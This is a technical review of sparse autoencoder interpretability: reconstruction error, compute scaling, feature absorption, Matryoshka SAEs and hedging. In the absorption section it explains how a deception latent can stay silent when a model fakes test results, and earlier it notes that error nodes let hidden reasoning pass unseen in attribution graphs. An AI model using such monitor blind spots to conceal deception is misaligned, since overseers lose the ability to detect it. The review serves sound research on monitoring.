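At a fixed L0, the nonlinear error made up about the same fraction of the activation's variance at every dictionary size. Suppose, for illustration, that a small SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear error, and a larger one leaves 15%, a third of it linear. The linear error falls from 10% to 5% of the variance, while the nonlinear error stays at 10%. Engels and colleagues saw this pattern both on average and on individual tokens, which would explain why large and small SAEs fail on the same tokens.

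They tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error without making the SAE less sparse. The first kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that picks latents for each activation step by step. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder probably isn't its main cause.

The other attempt used the SAEs of earlier parts of the network. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks between them, and each of these has its own SAE. A linear map from the reconstructions of these SAEs predicted up to about 10% of the layer 20 SAE's total error. This reduced the nonlinear error more than gradient pursuit did, but most of the error remained unexplained.

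This suggests that scale alone won't close the gap. A bigger dictionary can learn missing features, including many of Olah's rare ones, but on this evidence it leaves the nonlinear error unchanged. The fitted curve for the total error also levelled off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain even in an enormous SAE. The nonlinear error does fall as L0 rises, so larger SAEs could use more latents per token. That would make each explanation longer, though, and sparsity was supposed to keep it short. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was "still room to make SAEs better, not just bigger", and cautioned that the exact amount of introduced error remained uncertain.

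### Later measurements

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same analysis to SAEs trained only on clinical text, again with Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had smaller errors than the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if linear error consists largely of unlearned features, because an SAE that only has to cover medicine can use its latents to learn more of them. The result also suggests that specialising an SAE can reduce error only to the same limit as enlarging it.

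Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposed that the error contains information about how features combine. For example, "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". He trained a second network to predict an SAE's error from its latents, in the middle layer of a 3-billion-parameter model. This reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the improvement came from the linear part of the second network and only 4.5% from the part that represents combinations.

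A linear correction computed from the latents has the same form as the SAE's own decoder, so if both use the same latents, the correction should barely improve on a fully trained decoder. The large linear gain therefore suggests that the original SAE was undertrained, or that its reconstruction left out latents that the second network could use. This gain is weak evidence about combinations of features, and it comes from one layer of one model.

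The amount of dark matter also depends on how researchers count it. In some models nearly all of the variance lies along a single direction, which an SAE rebuilds almost exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates that direction from the rest, which it calls content. If w is the share of the variance along the dominant direction, then

unexplained share of content ≈ unexplained share of everything / (1 − w)

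For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained, so scoring them on total variance understated the error by a factor of about 890. Across the models tested, standard SAEs with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained, though they still did better than PCA with 64 components.

### Error nodes in circuit analysis

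SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, so researchers who wanted to trace a model's computation kept the error in the calculation. For each prompt, they computed the error e(x) once and added it back to the reconstruction, which left the activation and the model's output unchanged. They then built a graph with one node for each active latent and one for the error, and measured how much each node contributed to the answer.

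In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they found that circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour on the task, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that they reproduced about a fifth of the behaviour. Removing the residual stream's error nodes, which hold what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable latents worked only alongside activations that nobody had interpreted.

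Anthropic's attribution graphs use the same technique on a larger scale. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced the MLP blocks of a model with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a block's output from its input through sparse latents. In the cross-layer version, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. With the largest transcoder, an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

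To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's error back at every token and layer, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly. This match is guaranteed because the errors make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so it doesn't measure how good the transcoder is. Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They tested this separately by perturbing latents, and the effects generally agreed with the graph, with some deviations.

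The graphs do show how much they leave out. Each latent's input is the sum of the edges leading into it, so if a hypothetical latent receives 2 from other latents and 3 from error nodes, 60% of its input is unexplained. But error nodes have no incoming edges. A reader can see that an error affected a latent, but not what information it carried or which earlier tokens and latents produced it. An important step could pass through an error node unseen, so the absence of a path between two latents in the graph doesn't show that the model has no such path. Anyone using a graph to rule out hidden reasoning would have to account for this.

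The transcoder graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still work this way. Their source nodes are the input tokens' embeddings and the transcoders' errors. Only the embeddings are inputs to the model itself, and the errors represent computation that the transcoders failed to capture.

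## Missing features and compute costs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can't tell from an error vector which concepts an SAE has missed. In their May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic language model, Templeton and colleagues looked for missing concepts by name. Most of the paper describes what their SAEs found, including latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code and discussions of neuroscience. But they also measured some of what was missing and explained why they might never find the rest. In its public summary, Anthropic called the work the first detailed look inside a production-grade model, but conceded that finding a full set of features this way would be "cost-prohibitive".

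### Three SAEs on one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size they did not publish. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and they chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

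| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live latents, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counted as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary on the paper, asks how many non-dead features there were to find.

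The figure of 65% is probably a bit too high, because this test can't distinguish a dead latent from a rare one. For example, a latent that fires on one token in 12 million should fire about 0.83 times in the sample on average. The chance that it never fires, and is therefore counted as dead, is e^−0.83, or about 43%.

Dead features were the easiest problem in the Sonnet paper to fix, because most of it seems to have come from training technique, as Templeton and colleagues had hoped. A month later, Gao and colleagues published an SAE for GPT-4 with only 7% of its latents dead. It had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice as large.

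### The London boroughs

To find out whether an SAE had a latent for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a short phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description specifically picked out the concept. A latent just barely counted if its description mentioned mid-20th-century physicists, *especially* Feynman, but not if it mentioned mid-20th-century physicists *such as* Feynman.

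Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

This test can miss latents that exist, because the right latent might come sixth on the list or Claude might describe it too loosely. It can also pass a concept too easily, because one latent firing on one phrase is enough, and that latent might not fire on most other mentions of the concept.

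Claude's ability to name a borough also doesn't necessarily mean it has a feature for that borough. Templeton and colleagues noted that a model can identify a specific thing by combining several features. Their example was that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, though Buffalo arguably fits too. If Claude represents some boroughs this way, they have no separate features to find. The SAE's reconstruction may still contain the information, but someone reading through a list of latents would have trouble noticing that the model can identify those boroughs.

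Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest one. But some of the extra capacity went into feature splitting. The smallest SAE's single latent for San Francisco became two in the middle SAE and eleven in the largest.

### How common a concept has to be

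Templeton and colleagues then examined which concepts have a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts were a little rough, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb. Even so, elements whose names appeared often almost always had a latent, while infrequently named elements did not. The pattern was similar in the other categories.

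For each SAE, they found the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own latent. If N is the number of live latents and f is the concept's frequency per token, this happens at about

f ≈ 1/N

The measured threshold was consistently slightly lower than 1/N. Rescaling the frequencies by N made the curves for all three SAEs nearly overlap. "Scaling Monosemanticity" speculates that this is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a population is about 1/n times as common as the most common one.

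With 12 million live latents, the largest SAE has an even chance of including a concept that comes up once in 12 million tokens. A café that comes up once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer, so an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of its latents were still dead, it would need about 2.9 billion in total.

The SAE would need more data as well. Templeton and colleagues suggested that if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times before it learns it, the training data must grow in proportion to N. They also noted that the compute for training an SAE is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Together these assumptions imply that compute grows with the square of N:

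(1,000,000,000 / 12,000,000)² ≈ 83² ≈ 6,900

So including the café would take about 7,000 times the compute of the largest SAE, for one layer alone. Removing every dead latent would only bring the factor down to about 2,500. These numbers extrapolate a long way from curves for three SAEs, so they could easily be off by a lot, but better training technique alone clearly won't close a gap this large.

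The experiment couldn't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text from the effect of its frequency in Sonnet's, because the two texts were very similar and a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the SAEs' training text is what matters, researchers can change it.

### The limitations that the paper lists

Templeton and colleagues called some limitations of their work superficial. For example, the SAEs' training data included no images and no conversations in the chat format that Claude uses. They expected to fix this, and were encouraged that the latents fired on relevant images anyway.

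Scaling Monosemanticity describes some other problems as much deeper, including the lack of a gold-standard way to measure the quality of an SAE. The researchers wanted interpretable latents and used the training loss as a proxy. In their experience a lower loss tended to come with more interpretable latents, so they used it to decide how long to train the largest SAE. But when they tried a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, to reduce shrinkage, it improved their proxy metrics and made the latents less interpretable, for reasons they didn't know. Without a better measure, they had no principled way to choose between sparsity and accuracy.

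"Scaling Monosemanticity" says it is quite likely that the researchers were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and didn't know how they would recognise a complete set. The paper says that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model. It calls this untenable and says the field has to find much more efficient algorithms. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which depends on listing all of a model's features.

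Another problem was what Templeton and colleagues called cross-layer superposition. Nothing in training forces a model to compute a feature within a single layer, so it may spread the computation over several. For example, a 40-layer model might add 0.4 of a feature at layer 10 and 0.6 at layer 30. An SAE at layer 20 would then have access only to the 0.4. The residual stream helps by summing the contributions of earlier layers, but it can't include what later layers have yet to add. The researchers believed that many features in large models are spread out this way, and they didn't know how to solve the problem. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, which came a year later, are one attempt.

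Even a complete set of features wouldn't have been enough. Templeton and colleagues also expected features to be in superposition across attention heads, worried about interference between features in the model's weights, and pointed out that people can't inspect millions of latents by hand. They were "pretty persuaded" that superposition was a useful theory, but said that it hadn't been tested much. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful" for safety. All of these caveats remain in the paper. In the abstract of the version dated May 2026 in online listings, they say that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether it captures what the model computes.

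### Measuring what a latent misses

Templeton and colleagues also had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires. It is easier to measure, because researchers can collect text on which the latent fires and check it for the concept. For each of four latents, the team had Claude 3 Opus rate from 0 to 3 how well about 1,000 activations matched the latent's description. The strong activations all matched well, but the weaker ones were less specific.

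Measuring a latent's sensitivity requires a fair sample of text that contains the concept, whether or not the latent fires, and this is hard to get for abstract concepts. As a basic check, "Scaling Monosemanticity" used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in each language. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article about the bridge is a very easy test.

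In July 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to measure the sensitivity of four latents more systematically. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each latent's concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, and planned to count how often the latent fired on the relevant ones. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure the sensitivity of the paper's most prominent latent. The other three latents did not perfectly match the loose concepts the paper had assigned them. The researchers found some evidence that several latents together cover a broad topic, but weren't sure that this explained all the gaps.

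Sensitivity matters a great deal for monitoring, because a latent for deception with high specificity but unknown sensitivity is evidence of deception when it fires but can't be used to rule out deception when it doesn't.

### What Gemma Scope cost

Anthropic didn't publish how much compute its SAEs took, but Google DeepMind did for the public collection it released a few months later. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, reported using over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the figure as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the SAEs were trained on.

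That is much less compute than training the model took, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was too pessimistic, because these SAEs are much smaller. The main release has more than 400 of them, covering every layer and sublayer of the 2B and 9B models. Together they have a little over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. Anthropic's largest SAE has more than that for a single layer. At most places in the Gemma models, the widest dictionary has 65,000 or 131,000 latents, and only three layers of each model have one with a million.

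This is probably because compute is proportional to latents multiplied by data. Lieberum and colleagues trained the million-latent SAEs on 16 billion tokens and the 131,000-latent ones on 8 billion. With eight times the latents and twice the data, each larger SAE took 16 times the compute, not counting the compute for running the language model to get activations. If Anthropic's curve also holds for Gemma, an SAE with 131,000 latents has an even chance of containing a latent for a concept only if the concept comes up at least once in about 131,000 tokens.

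Storing activations was also a burden. At 4 bytes per entry, 8 billion activations from one location in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes to disk in total. They still recommended saving activations, because regenerating them with the language model typically costs at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days.

They described SAEs as an immature technique with no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. They also knew that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs find, and listed as an open problem measuring how much is missing and whether it matters in practice.

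### Cheaper SAEs and specialised ones

Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to reduce the compute needed. One was to use less compute per latent, perhaps with a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network runs for each input. The other was to learn rare features from less data, possibly by giving the SAE information about how the activations affect the model's output. In the café calculation, compute grows with the square of N because both the dictionary and the data have to grow. The first approach would help with the dictionary and the second with the data, so a large improvement in only one would still leave compute growing in proportion to N.

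*Group-SAE* (2024) trains SAEs on groups of layers, which reduces the compute needed to cover a whole model but doesn't obviously help with finding rare features in any one layer.

Specialised SAEs get around the problem by training on text from one subject. If a concept comes up once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a million tokens of medical text, an SAE trained on medical text might need only about a million live latents to have an even chance of including it. The SAEs for clinical text discussed earlier had smaller errors than general ones. But somebody has to choose the subject in advance, so this approach is much less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of than for a team that knows what it's looking for.

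The largest public effort by the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's technical summary, lists dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents for every layer, and of up to a million for the residual stream at four layers per model. But the widest dictionaries are no wider than those in the first release in 2024, and are about a thirtieth of the size of Anthropic's largest.

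Some of the effort went into cross-layer superposition instead. The release includes crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn from several layers at once, in this case four. It also includes cross-layer transcoders, but only for the two smallest models. The same team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped the release would be useful to others.

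## Feature absorption, or latents that fail to fire where they should

Once the Gemma Scope SAEs were public, researchers outside the large companies could measure sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues had found very hard, on many SAEs at once. In September 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues did this with spelling in *A is for Absorption*. Latent 6510 in one of the layer 3 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B (about 16,000 latents, L0 of 59) seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on many words that start with S but not on "short", although the model gets the first letter of "short" right.

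A different latent, number 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", and it also encodes that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise words that start with S, which gave them a direction for that concept. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

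They then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the right letter dropped. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered the preference by more than 6 units, and zeroing any other latent lowered it by well under 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" component of the "short" latent. They called this feature absorption.

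### Why training rewards the gap

Even a perfectly trained SAE would probably show feature absorption, because absorption lowers the loss. Let g be the direction of the general feature, "starts with S", and s the direction of the specific feature, the word "short". Suppose g and s are orthogonal unit vectors and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation on "short" is then g + s, and an SAE can reconstruct it in two ways.

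| Solution | Latents that fire on "short" | L0 | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | g at strength 1, s at strength 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Merged | (g + s)/√2 at strength 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are exact. With the λ of 0.2 from the earlier example, the penalty is 0.40 for the separate solution and 0.28 for the merged one. The general latent still fires on other S-words, so merging lowers the loss on "short" without raising it on the others.

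In the merged solution, the general latent must not fire on "short". An encoder vector of g − s achieves this, since it gives 1 on an ordinary S-word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The latent's decoder direction is still g, so it will look like a normal S latent to anyone who checks only decoder directions.

The saving depends on "short" always starting with S. If the specific feature often appeared without the general one, the merged latent would add g where it didn't belong, and the reconstruction error would go up. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents have no L1 penalty, but training still favors merging two latents, because this frees a place for a third and makes the reconstruction more accurate.

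### The first-letter experiment

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token in the vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that spelled out the first letters of words like "tartan" and "mirth" and then asked for the first letter of "dog". They recorded the residual stream on the token "dog". They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing. For each letter, they also picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly more similar than the rest.

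They repeated this for all of Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for the model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They measured each latent's precision and recall, which correspond to the specificity and sensitivity discussed earlier, and combined the two into an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Latent 6510 scored 0.81. No SAE matched the probes. Latents from very sparse SAEs had high precision and low recall, while latents from SAEs with a high L0 had low precision and high recall. The average F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters like Z did best at the lowest L0.

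Some of the misses were ordinary feature splitting. One SAE at layer 0, for instance, had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This is fairly harmless, since a person can find both latents and use them together. To separate it from absorption, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Find all the latents that share the letter. They trained a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and counted an extra latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.
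2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the probe is right, up to 200 per letter.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much zeroing each latent would lower the model's score for the right letter, relative to its average score for the other letters.
4. Count the token as absorbed if one latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than any other's and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

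The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the data, but the exact values don't seem to matter much. They thought any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The similarity threshold mainly spares them from running the slower test on latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of this model's residual stream, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the threshold removes nearly nine in ten unrelated latents. The rest can pass by chance, so the test of the latent's effect on the answer is still needed.

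The rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also covers only layers 0 to 17, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the original token no longer has any effect.

The absorption rate was higher for sparser SAEs and for larger ones. It varied a lot between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. The effect of size is more worrying than the effect of sparsity because scaling up had been the standard way to recover missing concepts. A larger dictionary has latents for more individual words, and each of these can absorb part of a general feature.

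Chanin and colleagues anticipated the objection that it's unfair to compare a latent with a probe trained for this exact task. They replied that these latents do look like first-letter latents, and that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves the way a person would expect after inspecting it. Their reply seems right to the extent that people wanted SAEs for readable latents. A bigger concern is that first letters are an extreme case. Every word implies its first letter, so every latent for a single word is a potential absorber, and few other concepts have so many potential absorbers.

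### From a suspected cause to a proof

The 2024 version of *A Is for Absorption*, also a NeurIPS workshop paper, covered one language model and one SAE design. Chanin and colleagues only suspected that absorption was caused by features that occur together, but they claimed that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE wouldn't solve the problem, and that there were "deeper conceptual issues in need of resolution".

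The version of *A is for Absorption* presented orally at NeurIPS 2025 makes the stronger claim that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the features form a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, a child feature such as "short" is present only if its parent, "starts with S", is too. The evidence came from a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features appear only alongside the common one, and changed nothing else. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the latent for the rare feature learned the sum of both directions.

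Their proof describes the amount of absorption with a number δ between 0 and 1. The general latent's encoder vector is g − δs and the specific latent's decoder direction is s + δg. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the general one is present alone with probability p₁₀, the average total strength of the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This falls as δ rises, from 0.30 to 0.25 in the toy model, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. The formula includes only how strongly the latents fire, but the specific latent's decoder direction also gets longer as δ rises. If the penalty is weighted by that length, as in the loss given earlier, the penalty on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This also falls as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty is still lowest at full absorption.

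The proof covers only this family of solutions and doesn't show that training will find the one with full absorption, but in the toy experiments training did find it. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on examples with both features, and not at all when the general feature was weak. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67. This is called partial absorption.

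They added SAEs for two more language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some with a fixed number of active latents. By then they had tested hundreds of SAEs, and every one showed absorption.

### What a silent latent means for monitoring

In the 2024 version, Chanin and colleagues gave the example of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour but often fails to fire on it. Suppose an SAE has one latent for deception and another for faked test results. Faking results is always deceptive, so the SAE lowers its loss by merging deception into the faked-results latent. The deception latent then won't fire when a model fakes its results, and someone watching only that latent would miss the deception.

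The usual checks wouldn't catch this. People mostly interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, so they don't see the texts on which it should fire but doesn't. Reconstruction error and added loss don't help either, since the merged latent reconstructs the activation just as accurately. Unlike dark matter, where the SAE's output lacks something the model uses, absorption leaves all the information in the output, but under a different latent.

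A monitor could instead measure how much of the deception direction is in the whole reconstruction, including the part that comes from the latent for faked results. But that is a linear probe whose direction comes from an SAE. Anyone with labelled examples of deception could train a probe directly, and in the first-letter experiment the trained probes did better than the latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs

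Two groups independently published the main fix in December 2024, a week apart and under the same name. The earlier write-up, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by Noa Nabeshima, starts with an example of absorption unrelated to spelling, from a small model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "her" and "girl", and on names like Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match often did not fire on Lily and Sue, which now had their own latents.

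In larger SAEs with the same L0, the general latent disappeared and only the specific ones remained. If every name has its own latent, nobody can tell from the latents' firing that the model treats some names as female. Nabeshima pointed out that this also makes circuits harder to read, because a computation that uses the concept "name" might show up as a hundred separate latents.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to rebuild the activation several times, each time from a longer stretch of the list. The main part of its loss is

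L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. The early latents have to do a good job without help from the later ones, so they tend to learn general concepts.

The example with g and s shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the general latent is in a small inner dictionary and the "short" latent is outside it. If the general latent fires on "short", the inner dictionary misses only s and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the inner dictionary misses both features and has an error of 2. With λ = 0.2 applied to both dictionaries, the total loss on "short" is 1.60 when the general latent fires and 2.28 when it doesn't, so absorption no longer lowers the loss.

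This only works if the boundary of some inner dictionary falls between the two latents. Nabeshima drew the boundaries at random for each training batch and suspected that some absorption would remain between latents close together in the list.

The two groups then combined their work. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with fixed inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared these with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of latents active per token. At an L0 of 40 the results were:

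| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a big reduction in absorption for a small loss of accuracy. The Matryoshka SAEs were also considerably better at removing one concept while leaving others alone. On most measures they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse. At finding concepts with a few latents, they had mixed results in the group's first post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, but consistently beat BatchTopK in the later paper.

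Training took about 50% longer. The added next-token loss was comparable to other SAEs' at high L0 but somewhat worse at low L0. Nabeshima's version, on the smaller model, often reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because an SAE without absorption has to use two latents on "short" where an ordinary SAE uses only one. On a chess-playing model, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage, and slightly worse results at high L0.

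Using three nested dictionaries instead of five lowered the added loss but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made the added loss and the interpretability scores much worse. Bussmann and colleagues still concluded that the problems of large SAEs were not fundamental limitations and that simple changes to training could overcome them.

### Hedging in small dictionaries

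Later in 2025, some of the people who had discovered absorption found a reason to doubt this. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines SAEs that are too small to have a latent for every feature. Suppose an SAE has one latent for g and none for s, and s is present in 20% of the cases where g is. If the latent fires at strength 1 whenever g is present, the direction g + 0.2s gives the lowest average squared error, 0.16 compared with 0.20 for g alone, so training mixes some of s into the latent. In the paper's toy experiment, the latent contained about a quarter as much of s as of g, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove the s component.

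They call this hedging, and it is close to the reverse of absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What drives it | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Features with a latent | both | only one |
| Relation needed | one feature implies the other | any correlation |
| Worse when the dictionary is | larger | smaller |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of the features that the new latents learned, the old latents' decoder directions should move as they lose those pieces. They compared this movement with what random directions would produce. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536.

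Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are small SAEs. Chanin and colleagues found that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss improved their results but eliminated neither problem. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs perform worse than simpler supervised methods, though their toy models and measurements don't establish this.

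Another possible fix, with the same weakness, is to make each latent use the same vector for encoding and decoding. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up post to the 2024 paper, reports that this eliminates absorption in toy models. The general latent then can't subtract s during encoding without also subtracting it during decoding. But some of the toy SAEs in the hedging paper had this constraint, and hedging still gave them the lowest loss.

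### Other work since 2025

Much of the later work assumes that absorption occurs and looks for better ways to measure or avoid it. The original measurement is slow, because it requires estimating the effect of many latents on the model's answer, and it fails in late layers. In the 2025 version, Chanin and colleagues suggested instead measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, counting full absorption when the main latents do not fire and another latent supplies at least 40% of the probe's direction. It applies the test to families of concepts as well as first letters. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) also counts partial absorption.

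Matryoshka SAEs also aren't guaranteed to learn the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features directly.

The word "absorption" has also started to drift. In *HiPACE* (2026) it means that several specific features, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit, which is roughly the opposite of what happens to "short". If k specific features are active together, separate latents cost λk in penalty. A single shared latent costs λ, plus a squared error of α² for each specific feature whose detail it loses. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

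λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.375. A reader comparing absorption results across papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

Researchers have also questioned how far toy models can be trusted here. Earlier studies each built their own small synthetic data sets, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a large common one with known features, correlations and hierarchies. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports toy results on absorption that differ from the earlier ones. The possible explanations it lists include its data, which had about eight features active at once, and its test for recovering a feature, which required a latent's direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the feature. The very clean absorption in the four-feature model may therefore depend partly on easy conditions,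 though the first-letter results on real language models don't rely on that model.

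## Latents that break into smaller parts

When the latent for "short" absorbs "starts with S", it carries two concepts. In the summer of 2024, some of the researchers who later built Matryoshka SAEs noticed that many latents in large dictionaries carry several concepts, even latents that look clear to someone reading the texts they fire on. They began to doubt that latents were basic units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define the canonical units that people had been hoping to find. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that only one such set exists, so different training runs should arrive at it. Complete means that no feature is missing, and atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a big enough dictionary would reach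 the model's true features, which would be canonical units.

A latent can have a single clear meaning without being atomic. For example, a latent that fires only on red triangles can be divided into "red" and "triangle".

### Why sparsity favours combined latents

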